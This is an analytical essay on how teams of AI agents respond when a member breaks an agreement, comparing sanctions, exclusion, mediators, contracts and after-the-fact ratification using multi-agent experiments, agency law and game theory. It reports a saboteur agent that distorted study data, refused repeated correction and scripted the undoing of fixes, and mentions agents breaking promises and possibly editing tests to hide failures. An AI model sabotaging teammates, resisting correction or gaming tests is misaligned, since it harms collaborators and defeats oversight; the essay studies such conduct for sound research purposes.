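*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared punishment with several alternatives. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to trade. An agent could cheat by accepting another's goods and delivering nothing in return. The researchers told every agent to maximize its own utility, and let the agents exchange messages and see how their partners had behaved before. After round 50, the researchers added traders programmed to cheat every time, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

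The table shows the average utility of an honest agent, summed over rounds.

| Mechanism | How it worked | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completed a trade if both sides delegated it | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents cut links to cheats and requested new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Graduated penalties | A warning, then rising fines, then suspension | 318 | 1,288 |
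| Messages only | No added mechanism | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A party that broke a signed contract paid 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone saw each agent's score | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | Filing a complaint cost 1, and a guilty party paid 5 | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent could pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once, with one model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

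They attribute the poor result for costly sanctions to free riding, with each agent leaving the punishing to others, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as it did with messages only. Instead, it did 41% worse in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. The punishments agents imposed, or their fear of being punished, probably caused much of the loss.

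The graduated penalties came closest to what Ostrom described. A program monitored each agent over five rounds and penalized violations with a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, and then a three-round suspension. An agent moved back down after two rounds without a violation. Honest agents earned 7% more than with messages only, and earnings were more equal than under mediation. But the program also counted low production and too few trades as violations, so an agent could be fined because others would not trade with it.

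### Exclusion and lighter measures

Choosing partners is a mild form of exclusion, and it raised honest agents' earnings by 12% compared with messages alone. Exclusion is easier in a market than in a software team. Each trader started with seven to nine partners and could do without one, but B and C need the storage module that only A is building.

The blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes an informal experiment in which six agents running a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, worked together on a study of random networks. Secret instructions led one of them to distort the results. In one run, the coordinator told the saboteur six times to fix its data. It refused, so the analyst excluded its data, which left the study incomplete. In another, the coordinator wrote a script that kept restoring the correct code, and the saboteur responded with a script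 that undid the corrections. When the saboteur was the team's auditor, it put its changes into everyone's code, and its version of the data remained at the end. There were only six runs with a saboteur, all using one model, but they illustrate the need for someone other than the offending agent to control who can change the files.

B and C have milder options. They can review A's changes before accepting them, which takes the reviewer's time but keeps A's work. They can leave A in charge of storage and give ownership of the shared interface to B. Or they can move A to work that nobody else depends on, such as the user guide, though they would lose A's knowledge of the storage code. Each option also lets A regain its earlier role. For example, if A gives notice of its next ten changes, B can check only every third change, and later stop checking.

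Exclusion is also less effective if A can join another team, unless that team has A's record and uses it well. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a new partner every round, together with a history of that partner's conduct. The agents cooperated far less than when they kept the same partner. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

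### Mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues also tested mechanisms that change the game. One is a mediator, a program that players can let choose their moves under rules they know beforehand. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by defecting directly and 0 by cooperating directly. If B does not delegate, the mediator defects for A, so A gets what it would have got by defecting directly. A therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and doesn't need to trust B.

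A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose A and B agree that a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 2 |
| **A defects** | A gets 2, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and any payment above 2 has the same effect. The payment goes to the player who suffered the breach and, unlike two rounds of mutual defection, destroys no value.

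The study used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and four games with conflicts like the prisoner's dilemma. Agents proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which better-scoring models became more common.

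| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these except the simpler reputation system can support full cooperation between rational players in the same strong sense, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue. The models still did far better with some than with others. The proof also doesn't rule out everyone defecting, which can still be rational if everyone expects it.

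Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval* but below messages alone in the market run by Ng and Shen. The agents in *CoopEval* almost always defected without help, while the market's traders already cooperated fairly well because they remembered their partners. Traders had to propose, review and sign a contract for each exchange, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they had messages alone. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, so a penalty of 6 did not always deter them. Mediation took one step and made cheating impossible once both sides had delegated.

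A contract can also prevent a breach instead of penalizing it. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each agent held chips of one color and had to spend a chip of a square's color to enter it, so it might need its partner to spend chips on its behalf. Partners could promise to do this later. Across six models, they failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models.

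The researchers then let agents negotiate contracts before they moved. In one version, the agreement was turned into structured data, and software transferred the promised chips automatically. In another, the negotiation stayed as plain text, and a separate model judged whether the agreement covered each move. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the software version and 46% with the plain-text version.

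The plain-text contracts seem to have made agents overconfident. Both versions of the contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish the game, so the agents still needed further deals. They proposed half as many with plain-text contracts as with the other version, and when they turned a deal down, they nearly always said the contract already covered what they needed. Most models played each board only once per version, so the exact rates are uncertain.

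The software version for A, B and C would be a repository rule that blocks any change to the interface until A has notified B and C. B and C would not need to punish A for forgetting, because the change would not go through. Such a rule covers only what its writers foresaw. It would also block A from fixing an interface that was corrupting records overnight, so it needs an emergency override that records who used it and why. Binding agreements would hold members to a harmful plan, such as the attack on Hugging Face, as firmly as to a good one.

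### When an agent has nothing to lose

A threatened penalty can deter A only if A knows about it before acting, expects B and C to impose it, and would rather avoid it. Many AI agents do not meet all three conditions. An agent that exists for a single session loses nothing if its teammates fine it afterwards, and its successor learns of the fine only if somebody gives it the record. Wyse and colleagues similarly argue that promises mean less from agents that people can start and stop at will.

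An agent can also have nothing to lose while it is running. In most of these experiments the agents lost points, which the researchers had often told them to maximize. A coding agent told to finish its module has no such score, and taking away its more valuable tasks may even make its job easier.

Someone other than A usually has something at stake. If A belongs to another company, B and C's users can refuse A's changes until that company fixes the problem. This penalizes people who can rewrite A's instructions or replace the model, although they may have done nothing wrong.

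Measures that protect the team do not depend on what A remembers or wants, and B and C can take them without first deciding whether A deviated by mistake or on purpose.

| Measure | Could it deter an agent with no stakes? | Does it limit the harm from another deviation? | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | No | No | The punisher's time, and whatever the fine destroys |
| Review of A's changes | No | Yes, if the reviewer spots the problem | The reviewer's time |
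| Automatic block until A gives notice | No need | Yes, for that rule | Some speed and flexibility |
| Moving A to separate work | No | Yes | A's knowledge of the old task |
| Removing A | No | Depends on its replacement | A's labor and unfinished work |

Removing A protects the team only if its replacement behaves differently. If A broke the agreement because its context window had filled up and the rule had dropped out, a fresh copy that starts with the rule may do better, at least until its own window fills. If the cause was the model or the instructions from A's user, a new copy with the same instructions is likely to break the agreement too, and B and C will have lost A's knowledge of the storage module without gaining any protection.

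## Approving a deviation afterwards because it turned out well

A's new lookup function made the program twice as fast and broke nothing, so B and C may not want to punish A. They may want to tell A that the change was fine and that it needn't worry about the missing notice. The problem with saying this is how it would affect what the three agents expect of one another afterwards. B and C can still keep the good code and treat A leniently.

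### Four separate decisions

B and C can respond to A's change in four ways, which are easy to run together.

| Response | What B and C decide | Was A's change still a breach? | What A owes them before its next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the code | The new format stays | Yes | Notice |
| Forgiveness | They go on working with A without the full sanction | Yes | Notice |
| Amendment | The rule about notice changes from today | Yes | Whatever the new rule requires |
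| Ratification | The change counts as authorized from the start | No | Unclear |

Only ratification changes the judgment of what A did. The decision to keep the code depends on how well it works and how much work it would take to go back, and it would be the same if a bug in the merge tool had produced the new format. Forgiveness is about how to treat A, and amendment applies to future changes by anyone.

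B and C can do the first three in one message. They could write that the new format stays, and that from today an agent may make any change that passes the tests for all three modules, as long as it notifies the others at the same time. They could also write that A's change on Tuesday broke the rule then in force, and that A keeps the storage module but will update C's unfinished code. If they ratified the change instead, they would have to drop the statement that A broke the rule, and A could reasonably ask why it had to update C's code.

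If A broke the agreement to get this format, keeping the code still rewards A for breaking it. B and C could take the reward away by restoring the old format, but that would leave everyone with a slower program.

Any leniency that depends on the result gives A a reason to gamble, whether the team ratifies the deviation or forgives it. If B and C waive the sanction every time a deviation succeeds, A has as little to fear as if they had ratified each one. Unlike ratification, though, forgiveness keeps the breach on A's record, where it can count towards a heavier sanction next time, and leaves C free to ask for compensation.

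### What ratification does in law

In the law of agency, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. This law has long dealt with agents who exceed their authority and bring back a good deal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of US law, gives the usual test. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it to act that way, and how the deal later turns out doesn't change whether it had that authority.

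The exception is ratification, which Section 4.01 of the Restatement defines as affirming someone's earlier act. The act then "is given effect as if done by an agent acting with actual authority" (quoted in an American Law Institute account of a court case).

Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, writes in her essay *Ratification* that the law requires a principal approving an agent's conduct afterwards to know all the material facts and make clear which conduct it is approving. *4.7 Ratification*, an instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, similarly requires a conscious decision made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

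DeMott illustrates the point with a lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. A fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers paid the client the same amount. The insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's money. The court would not accept this without looking further into the facts, because the client had signed nothing stating that taking the money meant approving the settlement.

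By this standard, B and C are not ready to ratify A's change if they know only that the tests pass and the program is faster. They would also need to know whether A forgot the rule or ignored it, and how close the change came to breaking the code C had not yet added.

Once a ratification takes effect, it applies from the moment of the act. DeMott notes that it normally releases the agent from the principal's claims and revives the agent's own claims, such as one for a commission. US law makes an exception for a principal who ratifies the act only to avoid a loss. For example, if an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can try to recover the money in the bankruptcy and still hold the agent liable. B and C may be in a similar position. If they have already built six hours of work on the new format when they discover the breach,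 they may keep it only to avoid losing that work.

French and Belgian law let a principal ratify a deal while expressly reserving its claims against the agent, so the principal can accept the result without excusing the agent who produced it.

The law is stricter about ratifying only the attractive parts of a deal. Most of the legal systems DeMott compares do not allow this when it would harm an outsider, and a principal who ratifies a contract is usually also responsible for any misrepresentation the agent used to obtain it. If B and C ratified A's change in this way, they would be approving A's silence as well as the gain in speed.

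The other agents could also appear to ratify the deviation without meaning to. Section 2310 of California's civil code, reproduced by Public.Law, allows a principal to ratify some acts merely by keeping the benefit while knowing what happened. That law doesn't govern a team of agents, but A may similarly infer approval if the others merge its code without comment. They could prevent this with one sentence saying that they are keeping the code but not approving how it got there.

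DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option. The principal can wait to see how the market moves and approve the deal only if it has become a good one, while the other party doesn't know whether the deal will hold. German law lets that party demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. Similarly, B could put off deciding until it had measured the program's speed, while C didn't know which format to write for. A team can avoid this by deciding at the next merge whether to keep the format.

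Legal ratification serves a purpose that a software team usually doesn't have. A principal may need approval to count from the original date to hold an outsider to a contract, since otherwise the outsider could say there was never a deal. B and C can use A's code without backdating their approval, because adopting the new format from today gives them the same program.

DeMott does mention one purpose that carries over, clearing up doubt about what the agent was allowed to do. If the plan said only that members should "coordinate on interfaces", B and C could fairly declare that A's change fell within it, and they should do so whether or not the change worked.

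*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system, still under construction, that checks each action by an AI agent against a signed statement of what the agent may do. If the system blocks an action or refers it to a human, the principal can approve it afterwards, but only by adding a signed record. Nobody can edit the earlier entry, so a teammate reading the log would still see that the action lacked authority at the time.

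### How approval could erode cooperation

The argument against ratifying lucky deviations has four premises:

1. A member that could gain by deviating holds back partly because it expects a sanction.
2. If the team ratifies deviations that succeed, the member faces that sanction only when it is unlucky.
3. Members foresee this when they decide whether to deviate.
4. Their teammates foresee it too, so they rely on one another less and check more.

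If all four hold, approving one good result makes the next agreement worth less to everyone.

Suppose A is thinking of changing the interface without notice. The change would earn it credit with its own user, which is worth 2 points to A but adds nothing to the program. The change has a 0.6 chance of working. If it works, the program gains 2 points in value, and if it fails, the team loses 5. The team can therefore expect

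0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8.

If B and C always impose a sanction that costs A 3 points, A ends up with 2 − 3 = −1 and is better off keeping the agreement. If they ratify the successes, A pays only in the four cases out of ten that fail. Its expected sanction drops from 3 to 1.2, so it now expects to gain 0.8 by deviating. The team still expects to lose 0.8. (That the two figures match is a coincidence.)

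B and C could try to restore deterrence by punishing failures more heavily. They would need a sanction s with 0.4s ≥ 2, which means at least 5 points instead of 3. The table shows the same calculation for other chances of success.

| Chance of success | A's expected sanction | A's gain from deviating | Sanction on failures needed to deter A | Team's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2.5 | −3.6 |
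| 40% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.3 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 5 | −0.8 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.7 | 20 | 1.3 |

With a sanction of 3, ratification makes deviating worthwhile for A once the chance of success passes one in three. Deviating benefits the team only when that chance passes five in seven, or about 71%. Between those points, ratification encourages A to take gambles that leave the team worse off on average.

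The one-in-three figure matches the limit on forgiveness in the repeated game. In this example, a team that approves every successful deviation forgives 60% of deviations, well above that limit.

Heavier sanctions on failures punish whoever is unlucky, and they only work if A has that much to lose. They also give A a strong reason to hide a failure. If A loses nothing for a success and 5 points for a failure, it may be tempted to edit a test until it passes.

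The time spent on checking is harder to estimate. Suppose B loses an hour whenever it builds on an interface that A has changed without notice, and a ten-minute check would catch the change. B should start checking once it thinks the chance of such a change is above one in six. If all three members check each of the others before every merge, they make six checks, which take an hour in total. The faster lookup function would have to save a lot of time to make up for an extra hour at every merge.

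### Where the argument is weakest

The calculation assumed that A wanted something for itself. An agent that cares only about the program has no private gain for a sanction to offset. If it knows that changing the interface has a 0.6 chance of success, it will leave the interface alone, because the change would hurt the team on average. B and C could approve every successful deviation afterwards without encouraging such an agent to deviate.

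Such an agent can still misjudge the odds. If A believes that the chance is 0.8, it expects the team to gain 0.6 points and goes ahead. C may have a better estimate because it knows what its unfinished code requires. Notice lets C object before the damage is done. If A concludes from an approval that notice is optional, the team loses C's information, even though no agent meant to exploit another. Among agents that share a goal, ratification seems more likely to do harm in this way than through temptation.

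The premise about foresight is doubtful for many AI agents. If A exists for a single session and nobody records how B and C reacted, the next storage agent can't take their approval as a precedent. B and C's successors also won't start checking because of a decision they never heard about. In such a team, ratification may have no effect on later agreements.

Teams keep task lists, logs and instruction files, and an approval recorded in one of them can reach agents that were not there at the time. On agency law, DeMott quotes a Restatement comment that whether an agent reasonably thought it had authority depends partly on whether the principal knew of similar acts before and accepted them. By the same reasoning, if the log shows that B and C approved four unannounced changes in a row, a new agent could reasonably conclude that the rule about notice no longer applies. Its own unannounced change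 might then not be a breach. An agent could reach this conclusion just by looking to past practice to learn what the rules mean, without being selfish or fearing sanctions.

Members may also be unsure whether the team will approve. Suppose B and C approve a share r of successful deviations. A's expected sanction is then 3 × (1 − 0.6r), which is still at least 2 if r is at most about 0.56. In this example, the team could approve half of its successful deviations and still deter A. One approval in an unusual case is therefore unlikely to ruin a team's agreements, but the danger grows as members come to count on approval. They may well come to count on it, because people readily judge decisions by their results.

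Another objection is that success tells B and C something about A. Suppose they think it equally likely that A is skilled or reckless. Skilled members succeed 80% of the time when they deviate, and reckless ones 50%. After one success, the chance that A is skilled rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62.

That is a small change for such an impressive-looking result. A failure would have changed the estimate more, lowering it to 0.29. Agent A would need five successes in a row to raise the estimate above 0.9, and each attempt would expose the team to a possible failure.

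B and C can learn more from how A made the change. Suppose nine in ten skilled members run the others' tests before changing an interface, and three in ten reckless ones do. If the log shows that A ran the tests, the chance that it is skilled rises from 0.5 to 0.75, however the change turned out. If A proves skilled, B and C have a reason to let it make more changes on its own in future. But A's skill has no bearing on whether it was entitled to make the last change or whether it will keep its word.

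The most serious objection is that some plans are too rigid. In the table, a change with an 80% chance of success benefits the team on average, so a rule that stops A from making such changes does harm. If B and C never reward anyone for breaking the rule, they may never learn this, because a successful violation can be the first sign that the rule is wrong.

B and C can act on that sign by amending the plan, for example to allow changes that pass every module's tests and that the team can reverse in one step, with notice afterwards. Similarly, under the Restatement, a principal can consent in advance to a specific act, or to acts of a specified type likely to come up in the ordinary course of the work, if the agent has disclosed what it knows. This permission lets A use its judgment when a change is likely to work, and C knows beforehand what kinds of changes A might make.

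Still, amendment doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone has to try the forbidden change before the team sees that it works, and that member is sanctioned for a change that benefits everyone. A can propose a trial on a separate copy of the code, which wrongs nobody. If the rules or the deadline make a trial impossible, B and C have good reason to forgive a member that took a sensible risk and reported it.

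### Agreeing to forget a breach

Teams also leave breaches unpunished because sanctions hurt the members who impose them. Once agent A has defected, A and agent B would both do better to skip the punishment, and since they can talk, they will probably agree to start again. If A expects this, the threat of punishment won't deter it.

In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin published a theory of which threats survive this kind of renegotiation, and Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray published a closely related one. A plan for a repeated game is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is an equilibrium and never leads the players to a point where they would both do better by switching to what the plan prescribes at some other point. A plan that threatens permanent defection fails this test because both players would rather return to the cooperative part of the plan, and a plan that threatens two rounds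 of mutual defection fails for the same reason.

A punishment can pass if the injured player benefits from it. For example, A might have to cooperate for one round while B defects. This deters A from breaking the plan if δ, the weight A gives the next round, is at least two thirds. B gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, so it won't agree to skip it. A must also be willing to accept the punishment. Defecting again would earn A 1 now but delay the return to cooperation by a round, so A does at least as well by accepting if δ is at least one third.

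Eric van Damme had found this result for the prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Maskin (1989) extended it in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* to a general theorem about cooperation when punishments cannot harm both players. Later theorists applied the idea to larger groups, where a defector does a favor for its next partner and gets nothing in return, while all other pairs keep cooperating.

This gives B and C a reason to prefer some sanctions to others. If they refuse to use A's module, all three lose, and B and C will soon be tempted to drop the sanction. If A has to spend an hour fixing C's code, C benefits from enforcing the sanction, so it is less likely to be dropped when everyone is pleased with the result of A's deviation.

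In 1997 the economist Barbara McCutcheon used the theory to argue that a small fine for meeting could help a cartel. Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high, and they need to threaten a price war against any member that undercuts the others. If they can easily meet again after someone cheats, they will be tempted to call off the war, which should make the cartel weaker. Firms would risk a small fine once to set up the agreement, but not again to forgive a cheat. By the same reasoning, AI agents that can message one another with almost no effort should find it hard to keep any threat credible.

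In a laboratory experiment reported in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), students played a two-period pricing game, changing partners after each game. Two players who charged the high price in both periods earned 180 points each. A player who undercut the other with a medium price earned 114 in the first period. If the partner retaliated with the low price in the second period and the cheat also charged it, the cheat ended with 144. If both charged the high price instead, the cheat ended with 234. Cheating therefore earned more than cooperating only if the partner did not retaliate.

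In one set of sessions, players could chat freely before the first period only. In another, they could also chat between the periods, after seeing whether their partner had cheated. Players who had the second chat cooperated more, although the theory predicts that it will destroy cooperation, and their cooperation stayed high through the ten rounds. Without it, cooperation fell for several rounds and then recovered, and the recovery was partly due to players learning to threaten a low price in advance.

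Players did renegotiate, as the theory predicts. After one player cheated on an agreement, someone proposed returning to the high price in 89% of the second chats, and 64% of those pairs did so. But 73% of the players who had been cheated also scolded the cheater, often in language the instructions forbade. Cooper and Kühn think the prospect of being scolded kept many players honest even though cheating was often profitable.

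Rebukes did not stop players from breaking agreements. Twenty of the 76 players were told off at least once, and they broke 49% of their agreements overall and 52% after their first rebuke. The other 56 players broke only 2%, though this comparison is partly circular because players were rarely told off unless they had cheated.

These players forgave the breach and condemned it in the same conversation. The experiment shows that dropping most of the punishment need not hurt cooperation when players still call a breach a breach. It can't show that ratifying the breach would have hurt cooperation, because no session tested telling the cheat that it had done nothing wrong.

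The result may depend on free conversation. In a follow-up by Cooper and Kühn, players could only choose messages from a short menu, and the chance to renegotiate made no difference. They cite a similar experiment by Andersson and Wengström in which the chance to renegotiate lowered cooperation. The menus had no message for criticizing a player who cheated. A team of agents that reports breaches only through fixed status codes could also lack a way to criticize the member responsible.

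Language models may also not mind a rebuke, whereas a person can dislike one even from a stranger they will never meet again. For AI teams, a statement that A broke the rule probably does more by helping others decide how far to rely on A. *Reneging and Renegotiation* offers a theory in which this information matters. It assumes that other players are likely to distrust the promises of someone who has cheated, so a cheat can't simply negotiate a fresh start. In some games this distrust allows much more cooperation than the standard theory does, but in others it rules out the best outcomes, however patient the players are.

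The Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners, behaved much like the players in the laboratory. Detailed notes survive from its weekly meetings. Genesove, in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, finds that the refiners used these meetings to interpret and adapt their agreement, to prevent innocent actions from being mistaken for cheating, and to decide whether someone had cheated. Members did cheat, but the others retaliated only in a limited way. The refiners kept working together, and they treated finding fault and revising the rules as separate tasks. Part of their restraint came from their contracts with selling agents, so their example does not prove that the meetings alone were enough.

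### Breaking a rule openly in an emergency

The best-known defense of approval after the fact comes from constitutional law. In 2003, the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed that officials may break the law to protect the public when they believe that nothing legal can prevent a disaster, but must openly admit what they have done. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to punish them, require them to make amends or approve the act. Gross proposed this because he thought that neither of two traditional approaches, keeping the law the same in a crisis or having it allow emergency powers, would always be adequate.

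Gross's reasoning depends on separating the act from its approval. Officials can't be sure of approval when they act, so they have a reason to hold back unless the danger is real. The law doesn't change, so the next official can't cite a new emergency power. The public also has to debate what was done in its name and take responsibility for its decision.

At the start of the Civil War in spring 1861, for example, President Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and navy without the authority of Congress. In July he told Congress that he had taken these measures "trusting then, as now, that Congress would readily ratify them". Congress ratified them in August. Lincoln was open about what he had done, as Gross would require, but he also had little doubt that Congress would approve.

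Critics warn that officials who are confident of approval lose the uncertainty that should restrain them. The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus has argued that Gross's proposal invites officials to act lawlessly, and that courts and legislatures can design procedures to keep emergency action within the law. A frightened public may also approve too easily, especially when the harm falls on a minority. And a series of approvals can become a precedent even if nobody changes the text of the law.

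Most of this carries over to a team, including the worry about minorities. If A's change saves B an hour but adds two hours to C's work, B will be more willing than C to approve it. A owed each of them notice separately, so B can give up its own complaint but not C's, and a two-to-one vote for approval would not settle C's complaint.

Gross's proposal does not support what A did, because there was no emergency and A told nobody. The proposal better fits the earlier case, in which the lookup function was corrupting records overnight and A immediately posted an account of its change. But A already had a valid reason to act in that case, so B and C would have no breach to ratify. A team can handle such cases with an emergency override written into its rules, which is the approach Gross's critics prefer.

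That leaves emergencies that nobody foresaw, where the comparison with officials is weaker. Doubt about later approval can restrain officials because they risk prison or the loss of their careers if they break the law, but an agent may have nothing to lose. Teammates also can't excuse an agent for exceeding limits set by the people who run it. An agent can usually stop its own work, warn those people and wait, whereas a president at war often can't.

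Where B and C do have the right to approve an emergency measure, they can keep luck out of the decision by asking whether they would still approve it if it had failed. Suppose the overnight repair had not worked and C had lost an hour to it. If A had good evidence of the corruption, tried to reach the others and chose a step it could reverse, they should approve the failed repair too. If they would approve only a successful repair, they are rewarding the result. For the faster lookup function, B and C would imagine that the new format had broken C's screens on the morning of a deadline, and that C then learned A had never sent a notice.

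## What happens when lucky deviations are rewarded

According to the erosion argument, if B and C approve A's change because it doubled the program's speed, A will give notice less often, and B and C will rely less on A's promises. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction, mostly with people. Some experiments measure how much a good result improves people's opinion of the decision behind it. Other studies look at what people do after a breach goes unpunished, and a few recent ones look at what AI agents learn from lucky results.

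### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The odds were the same in both versions, and students had been instructed to rate the quality of the thinking.

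Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the effect smaller.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online and showed each of them only one version. The ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Even among participants who said the outcome should not count, the ratings differed by 0.64 standard deviations. So B and C could intend to judge A by its conduct and still go easy on it because the program is fast.

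Results are sometimes useful evidence. Baron and Hershey note that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can learn something from the outcome, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide that information. If A's log were missing, a broken program would be some reason to think A had been careless. The students didn't need to infer what the doctor knew from the outcome, because they knew the same odds. B and C are in a similar position once they have read what A knew and which tests it ran.

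This kind of inference may explain much of the effect of outcomes on blame. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) reports two experiments, with 300 and 241 participants, that used stories about a man who confronts a suspected burglar in his home. In some versions he accidentally kills a family friend. When the outcome was worse, participants blamed him more, mainly because they thought he had been more negligent. In the second experiment, though, the outcome also directly affected how much punishment they thought he deserved. So a log showing that A took care might reduce the blame for a failure without removing the wish to punish A.

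All three studies are about the judges. They suggest that B and C will approve A's change too readily, but they don't show what A would do next.

### Fines follow results, exclusion follows intentions

Economic games can separate what a player tried to do from what happened. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* by Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), one player divided $10 by choosing and rolling one of three dice. One die favored keeping all the money, one an even split, and one giving it all away. Each die had a two-thirds chance of producing the result it favored and a one-sixth chance of each of the others. The second player saw both the choice and the roll, and could then add to or subtract from the first player's payoff.

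Second players responded to the choice of die, but the roll also had a large effect. Many penalized a selfish result even when the first player had picked a die that favored fairness or generosity. They penalized selfish results less when the first player had no control over the roll, so a dislike of unequal shares explains only part of the penalties.

*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) used a simpler version to compare punishment with partner choice. One player, the roller, divided $4 using one of two dice. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving the roller everything and a one-third chance of an even split. The fair die had the opposite odds. The other player, the responder, said what they would do after each combination of die and result, including the lucky case where the selfish die lands on an even split. Some responders could add or take away up to $2, and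 others could keep the roller for the next round or switch to a new one.

| | Responders who took the roller's choice into account | Responders who took the result into account |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or taking away money | 14 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Keeping or switching partner | 24 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

People choosing whom to work with paid far more attention to what the roller had tried to do. Martin and Cushman suggest that punishment evolved partly to teach, so people treat any bad result as a chance to teach a lesson. A partner's intentions better predict how that partner will behave in future than results do.

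Their game also shows why fining by results is a weak deterrent. A roller keeps $3.33 on average with the selfish die and $2.67 with the fair one, so a 67-cent fine for choosing the selfish die would remove the advantage. A fine for selfish results would have to be $2, because choosing the selfish die only raises the chance of such a result from one-third to two-thirds. It would also fall on a third of the rollers who chose the fair die.

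In a pilot version, responders who could punish a roller but then had to play with the same roller again almost never did so, and said they were afraid of retaliation. Members of a team usually have to keep working together, so B and C might not punish A's breach even if they disapproved of it.

Liddell and Kruschke (2014), in *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*, found the same split in a group. Each student played with four computer-controlled players, and each player could put up to 10 points into a common pool. The computer then raised or lowered each contribution by 2 to 4 points, and everyone saw both the intended and the actual amount. In the experiment that offered both penalties, 351 students could pay to fine a player or could exclude one for free. Fines depended more on the actual contribution, while exclusions depended more on the intended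 one.

In a further experiment with 258 students, the computer-controlled players punished one another based on either actual or intended contributions. Students copied whichever basis they saw when they excluded players, but not when they fined them. A team that habitually judges by results could therefore come to choose its members by results as well.

These findings complicate the erosion argument. People may not fine a lucky deviator but still avoid working with them, so the deviator doesn't necessarily escape a penalty, though it is harder to see. For example, B might thank A for the faster program and then stop relying on A's promises without saying so, and A would not learn that it had done anything wrong. However, the experiments involved people, and language models often punish quite differently.

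### What people do after a breach goes well

Sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger* describes how a group can grow used to a warning sign. On several early shuttle flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. The shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In January 1986 a seal failed on *Challenger* and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures, so the standard had shifted without anyone setting out to break it. A team that keeps approving unannounced changes could lose its rule about giving notice in the same way.

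Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organizations learn little from near-misses, in which only luck prevented a failure, because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards.

A few successes are weak evidence of safety. Suppose an unannounced change breaks a teammate's code one time in 20. Five such changes will all go well 77% of the time. If the risk were one in 100, they would all go well 95% of the time. Five successes are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, but a team that has seen five may feel sure that unannounced changes are safe.

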